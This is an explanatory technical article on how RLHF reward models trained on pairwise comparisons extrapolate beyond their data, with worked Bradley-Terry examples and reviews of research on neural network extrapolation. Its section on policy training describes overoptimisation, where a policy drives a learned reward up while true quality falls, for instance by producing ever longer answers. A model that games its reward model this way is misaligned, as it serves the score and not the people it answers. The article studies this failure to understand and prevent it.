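# How neural reward models score inputs their preference data never covered

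## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what the comparisons leave open

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to an item, such as a written answer, an image or a robot's movement. Developers train it on preference data, which records which of two items a person (or a program standing in for one) preferred in each comparison. They then train a second system, the policy, to produce items that the reward model scores highly. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model that writes the replies. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), its early applications were in control problems, and it became widely known through the release of ChatGPT.

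Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one or score answers on a consistent scale. But a policy can produce far more kinds of output than any set of comparisons contains, and the scores for outputs outside that set depend on how the network extends what it learned. This matters most for qualities people like in moderation, such as length, detail or strong colour, because the network's score can keep rising past the amount people like.

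### From one comparison to a score

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The record includes that choice but not the reason for it. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious.

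Call GPT-4's answer A and the other B, and write r(A) and r(B) for their scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, assumes that the difference between the scores fixes the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's score rises further above the other answer's. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one way to derive the formula. It assumes that each annotator perceives an answer's true score plus a personal bias, and picks the answer with the larger sum. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the formula holds exactly. A normal distribution would give a slightly different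 curve.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable. It does this by lowering the average log-loss, −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over all pairs in the dataset. Suppose a person chose A over B, and the network currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313.

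The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is −(1 − 0.731) = −0.269. If the two scores could move freely, a gradient step of size one would raise A to 1.769 and lower B to 0.231. The difference would then be 1.538, the probability 82% and the loss 0.195.

The reward difference this process reaches depends on how much people disagree. If four people judge the same pair and three pick A, the average loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.75, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. If all four pick A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.127 at a difference of 2 to 0.007 at a difference of 5, so no finite difference minimizes it.

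### What the loss fixes and what it leaves free

Adding 100 to every score does not change the loss, because (r(A) + 100) − (r(B) + 100) is still r(A) − r(B). Pairwise data therefore identify only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues stress. In RLHF the two answers in a comparison usually reply to the same prompt, so one can add a separate constant for every prompt without changing the loss, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. A network could score all answers about cookery ten points above all answers about law without increasing the loss.

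This freedom is harmless for the policy because the constant shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, which preserves their order. But it interferes with combining several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Adding a constant to the rewards of only some answers to a prompt can change how they rank against the others, and the comparisons rule this out only where they link the answers together. Suppose the data put A one point above B, and B half a point above C. Then A is 1.5 points above C and should win 82% of the time, although nobody compared the two. Now add D and E, which people have compared only with each other. Raising both of their rewards by 100 fits every comparison equally well, so the data do not determine whether D is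 better or worse than A.

If a model fitted a separate score for each item, it could learn nothing about items outside the comparisons. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* that a generalised Bradley-Terry model of this kind gives a score of zero to any item that never appears in the data. This happens because the method pulls all scores towards zero and no comparison pulls that item's score away.

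Preference data for language models consist almost entirely of such isolated pairs. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that uses the same formula. The Arena had 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, each answer is typically compared only once, with one other answer. N answers then give N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each answer reliably would take on the order of N log N.

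The network's shared parameters link the scores of answers that were never compared. A language model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers called features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). In the simplest design, a final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The same weights score every answer, so a comparison between two answers about South Africa also changes the scores of answers about Peru. Fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, so the data don't affect the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair.

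For example, let the score be w₁ times correctness (0 or 1) plus w₂ times length in hundreds of words, and let all the answers in the data be 100 words long. Length cancels in every comparison, so the loss is the same whether w₂ is 0.3 or −0.3. Its slope with respect to w₂ is zero, so plain gradient descent leaves w₂ at its initial value. If that value is 0.3, a correct answer of 2,000 words outscores an equally correct one of 100 words by 5.7 points. The model's predicted probability that people prefer the longer answer is then above 99%, even though no comparison in the data tests the effect of length.

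*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general measure of this weakness, called connectivity. For any two score functions that the network could represent, the measure divides how much they differ on the pairs in the data by how much they differ on the inputs of interest. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can reach. In the two-feature case it is zero if the inputs of interest vary in length, since two functions that differ only in w₂ agree on every recorded pair. The paper proves a bound on the error in score differences that grows as one over the connectivity, so the bound guarantees nothing when connectivity is zero.

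In tests on artificial data, low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. One would expect this asymmetry from a worst-case measure, because the functions that are hard to tell apart need not include the true one.

### Coverage, and the shapes a preference can take

The coverage of a preference dataset is the region of inputs where it has enough comparisons to constrain the score. Suppose a cook serves guests pairs of soups, each with between zero and four grams of salt per litre, and asks which they prefer. The coverage is that range of salt levels. Extrapolation is what a trained network predicts outside the coverage, such as the score it would give a soup with thirty grams per litre.

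Many reward functions can fit the same preference data equally well, and inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and its training to pick one of them. Similarly, two people can draw a line through the same row of dots, one with a ruler and the other with a flexible strip, and reach the edge of the paper in different places.

The guests' taste for salt is a single-peaked preference, meaning it rises up to a best amount and falls beyond it. A monotone reward never falls as the attribute increases. That suits wages, since few people would turn down higher pay for the same work, but not salt. (Some papers, including one by Fageot and colleagues, use "monotone" to mean that an item's score rises after it wins a comparison.) If every soup in the test had less salt than the best amount, the saltier bowl would tend to win each time, and a single-peaked score and a monotone one could fit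 the results equally well.

A score that rises without limit can come from the labels as well as from faulty extrapolation. If guests had kept choosing the saltier bowl all the way to thirty grams, the labels would have favored more salt throughout, and the network would have reproduced that preference. The two cases call for different remedies, so each example of a runaway reward requires checking whether the labels already favored more.

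### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a reward model by setting aside some of the comparisons and counting how often the model scores the preferred item higher. If the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, they cover the same kinds of inputs, so two networks that agree on those inputs get the same accuracy even if they differ greatly elsewhere. In the two-feature case, the models with w₂ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.3 would have identical held-out accuracy but would rank a 2,000-word answer in opposite ways. More held-out pairs of the same kind would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would not reveal this difference.

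Eisenstein and colleagues showed the effect in real networks. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. The seed controls the starting values and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. At the largest size, mean held-out accuracy was 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

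Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks. Some of that disagreement may reflect near-ties among similar candidates, but near-ties do not explain why the rank correlation between the models' scores fell as RLHF went on. It fell most where the training allowed the policy to move furthest. All the models for a task were trained on the same preference data, so the labels cannot account for their differences.

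Accuracy also drops when the test pairs come from another source. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following set, with fresh labels from a stronger reward model. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2%, and one trained on a dataset named SHP reached 78.4%. The two trained on comparisons that emphasise safety reached 74.8% and 74.0%, and their data had the lowest connectivity to the test set. Connectivity does not fully explain the ranking, since SHP had the highest of the four but came second. The drop is modest, since even the weakest model agreed with the fresh labels on about three pairs in four.

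*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) compares two training runs of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, using judges with similar benchmark accuracy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on outside tests kept improving with one judge and collapsed with the other. The judges were generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of producing a score. The collapse alone does not show whether the judge failed on inputs its preference data didn't cover or on ordinary inputs that the benchmarks had missed.

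*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives another reason why a reward model's accuracy often predicts little about the policy trained with it. Accuracy counts all wrong rankings as equally harmful, but some don't harm training and some even help it. A weak link between benchmark scores and the quality of the finished policy is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the reward model extrapolates badly.

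### Why training a policy leads outside coverage

During training, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more probable. This changes the next batch of outputs, but the comparisons behind the reward model stay the same. If scores are still rising with length at the longest answers the comparisons cover, longer answers become more common, and the next round starts with outputs further from the comparison data.

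Selecting the highest-scoring outputs from many candidates makes this problem worse. Some of those outputs are good, but others have scores that are too high by mistake, and such mistakes are most likely where no comparison has corrected them. With enough selection pressure, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly cautions that its own reference judge's agreement with the labels of a fixed dataset does not establish that the judge's preferences are reliable on what a policy writes later.

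The usual safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving away from the starting policy. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. A larger τ keeps the two closer. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty does not correct errors in the reward model. They also note that the starting policy is generally not the system that wrote the compared answers, so staying near it does not guarantee staying within the range the comparisons cover. Developers also want the policy to move, since it gains nothing from training if it stays where it started.

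Reward functions that fit every comparison equally well have the same loss, so the loss cannot determine which of them training produces or how it scores other inputs. Those scores depend on inductive bias, which here means the network's architecture, its initial weights and the path that training takes. In the experiment with 25 reward models, changing the pretraining seed was enough to change which output scored highest.

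## A calculated example: a preference for a moderate amount, fitted from one side

The choice among scores that fit the data equally well is easiest to follow where the true reward is known. Suppose people like an answer to contain some examples, but not too many, and that six is the best number. Let x be the number of examples, and let the true reward be

r(x) = −(x − 6)² / 8.

The reward is 0 at six examples, −0.125 at five or seven, −2 at two and −4.5 at twelve. People choose between two answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. All the numbers in this example are calculated from the formula, not measured.

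The preference data compare only 2 examples with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 5. Each pair appears equally often, and enough times that sampling noise is negligible. The reward differences are 0.875, 0.625 and 0.375, so the answer with more examples wins 70.6%, 65.1% and 59.3% of the time. Its advantage shrinks closer to the peak, but it wins most of the time in every pair, and no pair includes the peak.

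### Four scores for the same comparisons

The simplest score is a straight line, w times x. Every pair in the data differs by one example, so the line predicts the same win rate, σ(w), for all three. The log-loss is lowest when σ(w) equals the average of the actual win rates, 65.0%, so w is ln(0.650 / 0.350), or about 0.62. Twelve examples then score 4.33 points more than five, and the model predicts a 98.7% probability that people prefer twelve, when the true probability is 1.2%.

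The line can't match all three win rates, but a score that matches them exactly can be almost as wrong. Suppose we join the known points with straight segments and continue the last slope, 0.375, beyond five. Twelve then scores 2.625 points higher than five, which gives a 93% predicted probability that twelve is preferred. If the score instead stays flat after five, the predicted probability is 50%.

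A quadratic, ax + bx², gives the right answer. Going from x to x + 1 examples changes its value by a + b(2x + 1), so fitting the data requires a + 5b = 0.875, a + 7b = 0.625 and a + 9b = 0.375. The solution is a = 1.5 and b = −0.125, which puts the peak at six examples.

| Score | Predicted win rates of 3 over 2, 4 over 3, 5 over 4 | Average log-loss | Predicted probability that 12 beats 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
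| Straight line | 65.0%, 65.0%, 65.0% | 0.647 | 98.7% |
| Exact fit, last slope continued | 70.6%, 65.1%, 59.3% | 0.643 | 93.2% |
| Exact fit, flat after 5 | 70.6%, 65.1%, 59.3% | 0.643 | 50.0% |
| Quadratic | 70.6%, 65.1%, 59.3% | 0.643 | 1.2% |

The three exact fits have identical losses, and the straight line's loss is only about 0.005 higher. All four scores have the same held-out accuracy, 65.0%, the highest any score can reach on these data.

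A policy trained on the straight line, or on the continued slope, can always raise its score by adding more examples. If the score is flat beyond five examples, adding more doesn't change it. A policy that stopped at five would lose only 0.125 points of true reward, while one that went on to twelve would lose 4.5. Theorems on how networks continue a function beyond their training data are relevant to which of these scores a trained network would resemble.

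The example does not contradict proofs that comparisons can reveal the true reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if infinite, exhaustive comparisons would determine a reward that leads to the same behavior as the true one. The example uses infinitely many comparisons, but they are not exhaustive.

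### What the quadratic owes to its assumptions

The quadratic succeeds because the true reward is also quadratic. In psychology, it corresponds to Coombs's ideal point model, in which people prefer whichever item lies closer to a point they consider best. *As you like it* (2018) notes that this makes too much of a feature as undesirable as too little. The straight line is a "vector model", which marketing researchers contrast with the ideal point model. In vector models, the preferred amount of an attribute is infinite, as *Subjective Evaluation of Forms in an Immersive Environment* (2007) explains.

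*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) combines the ideal point with Bradley-Terry noise. In one dimension, the reward difference between items p and q is k[(q − w)² − (p − w)²], where w is the ideal point and k sets how consistently people choose. The example uses w = 6 and k = 1/8. If k were known in advance, comparing 2 with 3 would be enough to find the peak, since (2w − 5)/8 = 0.875 gives w = 6. The model's predictions about larger numbers would then come entirely from the assumed shape.

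The same assumption can produce a peak where none exists. Suppose people always preferred more examples, with a true reward of 0.5x, and the developer fitted an ideal point with k fixed at 1/8. On the same three pairs, the best fit would put the ideal at about 5.5 examples. If k is free to vary, the fit can avoid this, because the curve approaches a straight line as k shrinks towards zero and the ideal point moves towards infinity.

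Fitting the quadratic also requires enough variety in the pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They show that the fitted weights approach the true ones as data accumulate, but they measure the error only along directions in which the compared items differ. In the example, the features are x and x², and the three pairs differ by (1, 5), (1, 7) and (1, 9), which is enough to determine both weights. If people had compared only 2 with 3, the data would determine only the sum a + 5b, and a straight line with slope 0.875 would fit as well as the true quadratic.

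With finite data, chance also affects the fit. With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of b is about 0.075 and its true value is −0.125, so the estimate would come out positive in roughly one dataset in twenty. The fitted reward would then rise ever faster with the number of examples. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes a related failure, in which statistical error makes poor choices look good when the dataset rarely covers them. More comparisons of the same kind reduce these errors but don't help to choose among the three exact fits in the table.

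### When a few comparisons do cross the peak

A preference for a moderate amount can also turn into a monotone reward when the data extend past the peak. Suppose 10% of the comparisons are between 7 and 8 examples, and the original three pairs share the other 90% equally. People prefer 8 examples to 7 only 40.7% of the time, so the data now contain direct evidence that there can be too many examples.

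A straight line averages this evidence with the rest. Across all the comparisons, the larger number wins 62.6% of the time, which gives a slope of about 0.51. The model still gives a 97% probability that people prefer twelve examples to five. It also predicts that eight beats seven 62.6% of the time, which is wrong even though that pair is in its training data. The error lowers held-out accuracy only slightly, from a possible 64.4% to 62.6%.

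The slope would fall to zero if the 7-against-8 comparisons made up about 62% of the data. Above that share, the line would slope down, and the model would wrongly score two examples higher than five.

If the extra 10% of comparisons are between 5 and 12 instead, the best slope is about −0.15, so the fitted reward falls with the number of examples instead of rising, even though people's preferences are the same in both datasets. These comparisons have a large effect because the two answers are seven examples apart, so each unit of slope changes their predicted reward difference by seven, and because people nearly all agree on which is better. The line would be flat if such comparisons made up only about 4% of the data. At 10%, the model predicts a 39% probability that people prefer five examples to two, when the true probability is 87%.

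### Why the fit depends on which pairs people compare

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Fitting such a model finds the best approximation it allows, and the mix of data determines which errors count most.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is the log of the ratio of the trained policy's probability for that answer to the starting policy's, multiplied by a constant. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and there are infinitely many of them, DPO selects the implicit reward, among those its policy can express, whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to people's true ones.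 It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence and weights each pair by how often it appears. The straight-line fit does the same with straight lines in place of implicit rewards.

Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, α, which limits its implicit rewards to the form (α, −α, 0). If comparisons of the first answer with the third dominate the data, fitting makes α positive, which ranks that pair correctly. But it also ranks the first answer above the second, which has the highest true reward, and training lowers the policy's average true reward. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the calculated α is about −0.43, and the second answer correctly ranks first.

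The dependence can arise even when every answer has its own freely adjustable score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suppose that both answers in each comparison come from the same sampling distribution. They show that under the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, each answer's predicted win rate against a random rival from that distribution equals its actual win rate. The predictions for individual pairs can be wrong as long as the errors average out for each answer.

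Now suppose the fit is wrong about one pair, and one answer in that pair starts to appear in more comparisons. The other answer's predicted and actual averages no longer match, so the old scores are no longer the best fit. This is the core of Munos and colleagues' proof that, if no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appears, even with infinite data.

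One of their examples has three people who each rank three answers consistently. Two of the three people prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. If all three answers appear equally often, they get equal scores. If the second appears twice as often as each of the others, the best-fitting scores are roughly 0.17, 0 and −0.17. The first answer's score rises because it is now compared more often with the second, which most of the three people rank below it.

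The straight line in the worked example falls under the result of Gopalan and colleagues, in which the available functions are too limited. The theorem of Munos and colleagues doesn't cover it, because the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and a separate score for each number of examples would reproduce them.

Disagreement between people is a common reason for the Bradley-Terry model to fail. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out that a group may not follow the model even if each person in it does. In one of their examples, half the people assign three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half assign them 3, 9 and 4. When the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, the fitted ranking of the other two reverses, even with complete coverage and unlimited data. They found the same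 sensitivity using survey answers from 5,101 people about buying an electric car, where a modest change in the assumed sampling changed which option ranked first.

Misspecification can also make a reward model wrongly favour a moderate amount. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly likes long summaries, one strongly likes short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Averaged over people, short and long summaries have the highest reward, but the fitted model ranks medium ones first. Whether the error favours more, less or the middle depends on the preferences and on the pairs compared.

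### Two causes and their remedies

A monotone reward can therefore come from missing data or from too simple a function. An overly simple function mispredicts pairs that are in the data, so a developer can detect it by comparing predicted and actual win rates at different amounts of the attribute. This comparison doesn't reveal missing data, as the three exact fits in the table show.

A function that is too simple can be replaced with one that can curve. Sun and colleagues trace this choice through the statistical literature on Bradley-Terry models. Springall (1973) made ability a linear combination of features, and De Soete and Winsberg (1993) used splines, which are smooth curves built from short pieces. In robotics, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) replaces linear rewards with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown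 function. In its example, a robot throws a ball at targets. A nonlinear reward can describe every arrangement of targets with two features, speed and angle, while a linear reward would need several more. For language models, *PAL* (2024) proposes using the ideal point model in reward learning.

To model preferences on the far side of the peak, a developer needs comparisons from that side or an assumption about the curve's shape that holds there, not just a more flexible model. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), an economics paper on survey design, shows one way to collect such evidence. Respondents choose from sets of options anchored at different corners of the answer space, so their choices close in on the ideal from several directions. A survey that used only one corner would produce one-sided data like that in the example.

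Choosing pairs well also reduces the number of comparisons needed. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* notes that its method favors pairs that are far apart when the noise parameter is constant, much as the 5-against-12 comparisons had the greater effect on the straight line. But it says people are usually most confident when two items are a suitable distance apart, so very distant pairs may be less informative in practice than the formula implies.

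Adding the 7-against-8 comparisons wasn't enough with a straight-line score, and an exact fit wasn't enough with one-sided data, but the two remedies do better together. If the score built from straight segments keeps its slope of 0.375 up to seven examples and then falls by 0.375 per example, as the comparison of 7 with 8 suggests, the predicted probability that twelve beats five drops from 93% to 25%. The model now ranks the two answers correctly, although its prediction is still far from the true 1.2%. Part of the remaining error arises because no comparison links seven or eight examples with five or fewer.

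Munos and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a preference model, a network that takes both answers and predicts which one people prefer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictions for pairs in the data do not depend on how often each pair appears. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence can return with finite data or an approximate model. If nobody has compared twelve examples with five, the training data also contains no evidence of which people prefer.

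### The nearest experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward network on a known single-peaked preference after removing the comparisons from one side of the peak. The closest is a small simulation in an appendix to *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback. It has 100 numbered actions, each with its own score, and 100 million comparisons. The preferred action in each comparison comes from a distribution centered on action 70, and the rejected one from a distribution of the same width centered on action 40. Fitting the scores with the Bradley-Terry loss gave the values the paper's theory predicted.

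If both distributions are bell curves (the printed formula omits the minus sign this requires), the score of action i is the logarithm of the ratio between them, which is 0.06i − 3.3. The score therefore rises in a straight line and is highest at action 100, even though the preferred actions cluster around 70. Actions near 100 are rare, but when one appears, it is almost always the preferred action in its pair. Action 100 is preferred to action 70 in about 86% of their comparisons.

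The simulation cannot test extrapolation, because it fits a separate score for each action and its data cover all 100 actions. Its monotone reward comes entirely from the labels. The same arithmetic would apply to any dataset that always labels one system's answers as better than another's. If the preferred system's answers tend to be longer, the fitted reward can keep rising with length well past that system's usual length.

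## What neural networks predict outside their training data

In the calculated example, three different scores fitted the comparisons exactly, although past five examples one kept rising, one went flat and one turned down. Whenever a network learns a function from a limited range of inputs, the data likewise leave the function's values outside that range undetermined. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a sine wave and a ninth-degree polynomial that stays within 0.01 of it between −π and π. At 2π the sine is zero, but the polynomial is about 11.9. Infinitely many functions agree this closely on a finite range and differ by any amount outside it.

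Trained networks still behave fairly regularly outside their data because of their inductive bias, but two sets of experiments found different patterns. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that predictions continue in a straight line. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards a constant. A reward model that continued in a straight line could keep raising its score as an attribute increased past the amount people like, while one that drifted towards a constant would eventually stop raising it.

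### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through an activation function. The paper's main results use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. With one input x, a ReLU unit computes max(0, wx + b), so its graph is flat on one side of a single bend and a sloped line on the other. A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of these units, so its graph is made of straight pieces and continues in a straight line beyond the outermost bends.

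The architecture alone doesn't determine where the last bend lies, so the network could still bend many times just outside the data. Xu and colleagues prove a stronger result about a two-layer ReLU network f trained with squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between each prediction and its target. Let v be any direction from the origin, and move out along it to the point tv. As t grows, the change in the prediction over a further step,

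f((t + h)v) − f(tv),

approaches β_v h, where β_v is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so going twice as far out halves the bound on it.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, a particular random initialisation and gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Under those conditions, training gives the same result as kernel regression, which predicts by adding up weighted similarities to the training points. For a ReLU network, the similarity between a distant input and a training point grows almost in proportion to the distance, and so does the prediction.

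To test finite networks, Xu and colleagues trained perceptrons with two or four layers on simple curved functions, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each network, they picked 5,000 random directions, took about 100 predictions along each one from the edge of the data outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. In more than 96% of cases the line's R² was above 0.99, meaning it accounted for over 99% of the variation in the predictions. The paper's main text reports this as "always". Because the predictions extended to ten times the range of the data, the fit could miss a bend close to the edge.

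The theorem and the R² values do not establish whether the line goes up or down, but smaller tests give some evidence. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained ReLU networks on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic, with five random seeds each. The networks typically continued the trend they had at the edge of the data. A score fitted only to the near side of a peak would therefore tend to keep rising beyond the data, while one fitted to both sides would tend to keep falling.

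A straight-line continuation is wrong for most curved targets. The networks trained by Xu and colleagues had large errors outside their training data on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. In a simple example from *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), a network learns x² between −3 and 3. If its slope near 3 is about 6, it continues as roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27, while the true value is 36.

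ReLU networks can extrapolate a peak correctly if its sides are straight lines. According to Rocha and colleagues, a network trained on |x| over an interval that includes the bend at zero extends the function beyond that interval with essentially no error. Turned upside down, |x| has the shape of a preference that rises steadily to a best amount and then falls steadily. But the training data must include the bend, and even then the network may fail. Xu and colleagues also trained networks on |x|, and some extrapolated it correctly while others with different training settings did not.

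Even when the true function is linear, the training data must cover enough directions for the network to extrapolate well. Under the same assumptions as before, Xu and colleagues prove that the network converges to a linear target everywhere as data accumulate, provided the training inputs come from a region that surrounds the origin. With d inputs, 2d examples are enough if there is one in each direction along each of d perpendicular axes. In their experiments, errors outside the training data became much larger when they held one input fixed during training or allowed only positive values for some inputs. The coverage requirement is stricter than for linear regression because a ReLU network can have different slopes in different directions.

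Xu and colleagues connect this to misleading correlations, such as camels appearing only in deserts in a photo collection. A preference dataset could have a similar gap if its long answers were always correct. It would then contain no evidence of how people judge long, wrong answers, and the network could score them very inaccurately even if people's true preferences were linear in both length and correctness.

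### How the activation function changes the continuation

Tanh and sigmoid are S-shaped activation functions that level off at both ends, so a network built from them must level off too. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. The rate depends on the trained weights, so the theorem alone can't be used to predict how soon a given network levels off.

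The 2025 paper *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* trained three small networks to predict how far soil sinks under a load, using the first two years of measurements. The networks had the same architecture except for the activation function, and all three fitted those two years to within about 2 to 3 mm. When they predicted up to ten years, the ReLU network's predictions kept increasing in a straight line, with a typical error of 104 mm. The tanh and sigmoid networks' predictions levelled off too early, with a typical error of 32 mm.

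A network's predictions can keep rising beyond the edge of the data before they level off. When Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with a sigmoid network, the target was 9 at both edges, but the predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If a reward model behaved this way on the rising side of a peak in human preference, the policy could still gain reward by going well past the amount people like, even though the reward would have a ceiling.

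Rocha and colleagues also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A GELU unit's output grows in a nearly straight line for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. A trained network usually contains units whose input weights have opposite signs. These units grow on opposite sides, so the network as a whole usually doesn't flatten on either side.

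A 64-unit network fitted to x² had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Its slope was 5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left, so its predictions rose in both directions. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Of 15 networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 had predictions that grew without limit on both sides. In the other network, every input weight was positive after training. Close to the data, between 3 and 6 on either side, the GELU network fit the quadratic better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks.

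A network's predictions can also keep curving indefinitely outside its training data. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply features together, reports that these networks' predictions along a ray can follow a polynomial instead of a straight line. A polynomial could reproduce a peak in the target function, but only if its degree matches the target's. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with a squaring activation extrapolated quadratics well, while a four-layer one did not, because extra layers produce higher powers. Tanh networks likewise extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough, but extrapolated other functions poorly.

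Changing how a network combines its parts can improve extrapolation without fully solving it. Dakhmouche and Gorji added together sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. Compared with a standard network, this cut the squared error outside the training data from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine wave and from 0.22 to 0.15 on a quadratic. On a tanh target, which the standard network already extrapolated well, the error rose from 0.002 to 0.008.

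Another way to limit growth is layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's features to a standard size. Ziomek and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide ReLU network without it can produce unlimited outputs after training on some finite datasets. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the expected output stays within a finite bound for every input. In their small networks, predictions with normalisation quickly levelled off outside the training data. The bound doesn't make the output accurate, so the reward can still be highest at the wrong amount. The guarantee also depends on how the network is trained, since they show that some weight settings fit the data perfectly but give unlimited outputs despite normalisation.

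### What smoothness settles

Smoothness can mean a limit on how steep a function is or on how much it bends, and these limits have different effects outside the training data. The difference matters because people sometimes expect a network that has learned a smooth function to extrapolate sensibly.

A limit on steepness restricts how fast a score can change but not whether it rises or falls. If each extra example in an answer can change the score by at most one point, seven more examples can raise or lower the score by up to seven points, or leave it the same. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) constructs ReLU networks with one input that pass through every training point, have the lowest possible maximum slope and stay constant outside the data. Continuing the last slope in a straight line would keep the same maximum slope, since that slope already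 occurs within the data, so the steepness limit gives no reason to prefer either continuation.

A penalty on changes in slope alone favours extending the reward in a straight line beyond the training data, because levelling off or turning down would add to the penalty. If a developer trained a reward model with this penalty on data where the reward only rises, the predicted reward would keep rising past that data.

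Many developers instead penalise the size of a network's weights. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out what this implies for a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and no limit on the number of units. They measured weight size as half the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the biases, which are the constants added to each unit's sum. The smallest weight size that can produce a function f is

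max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

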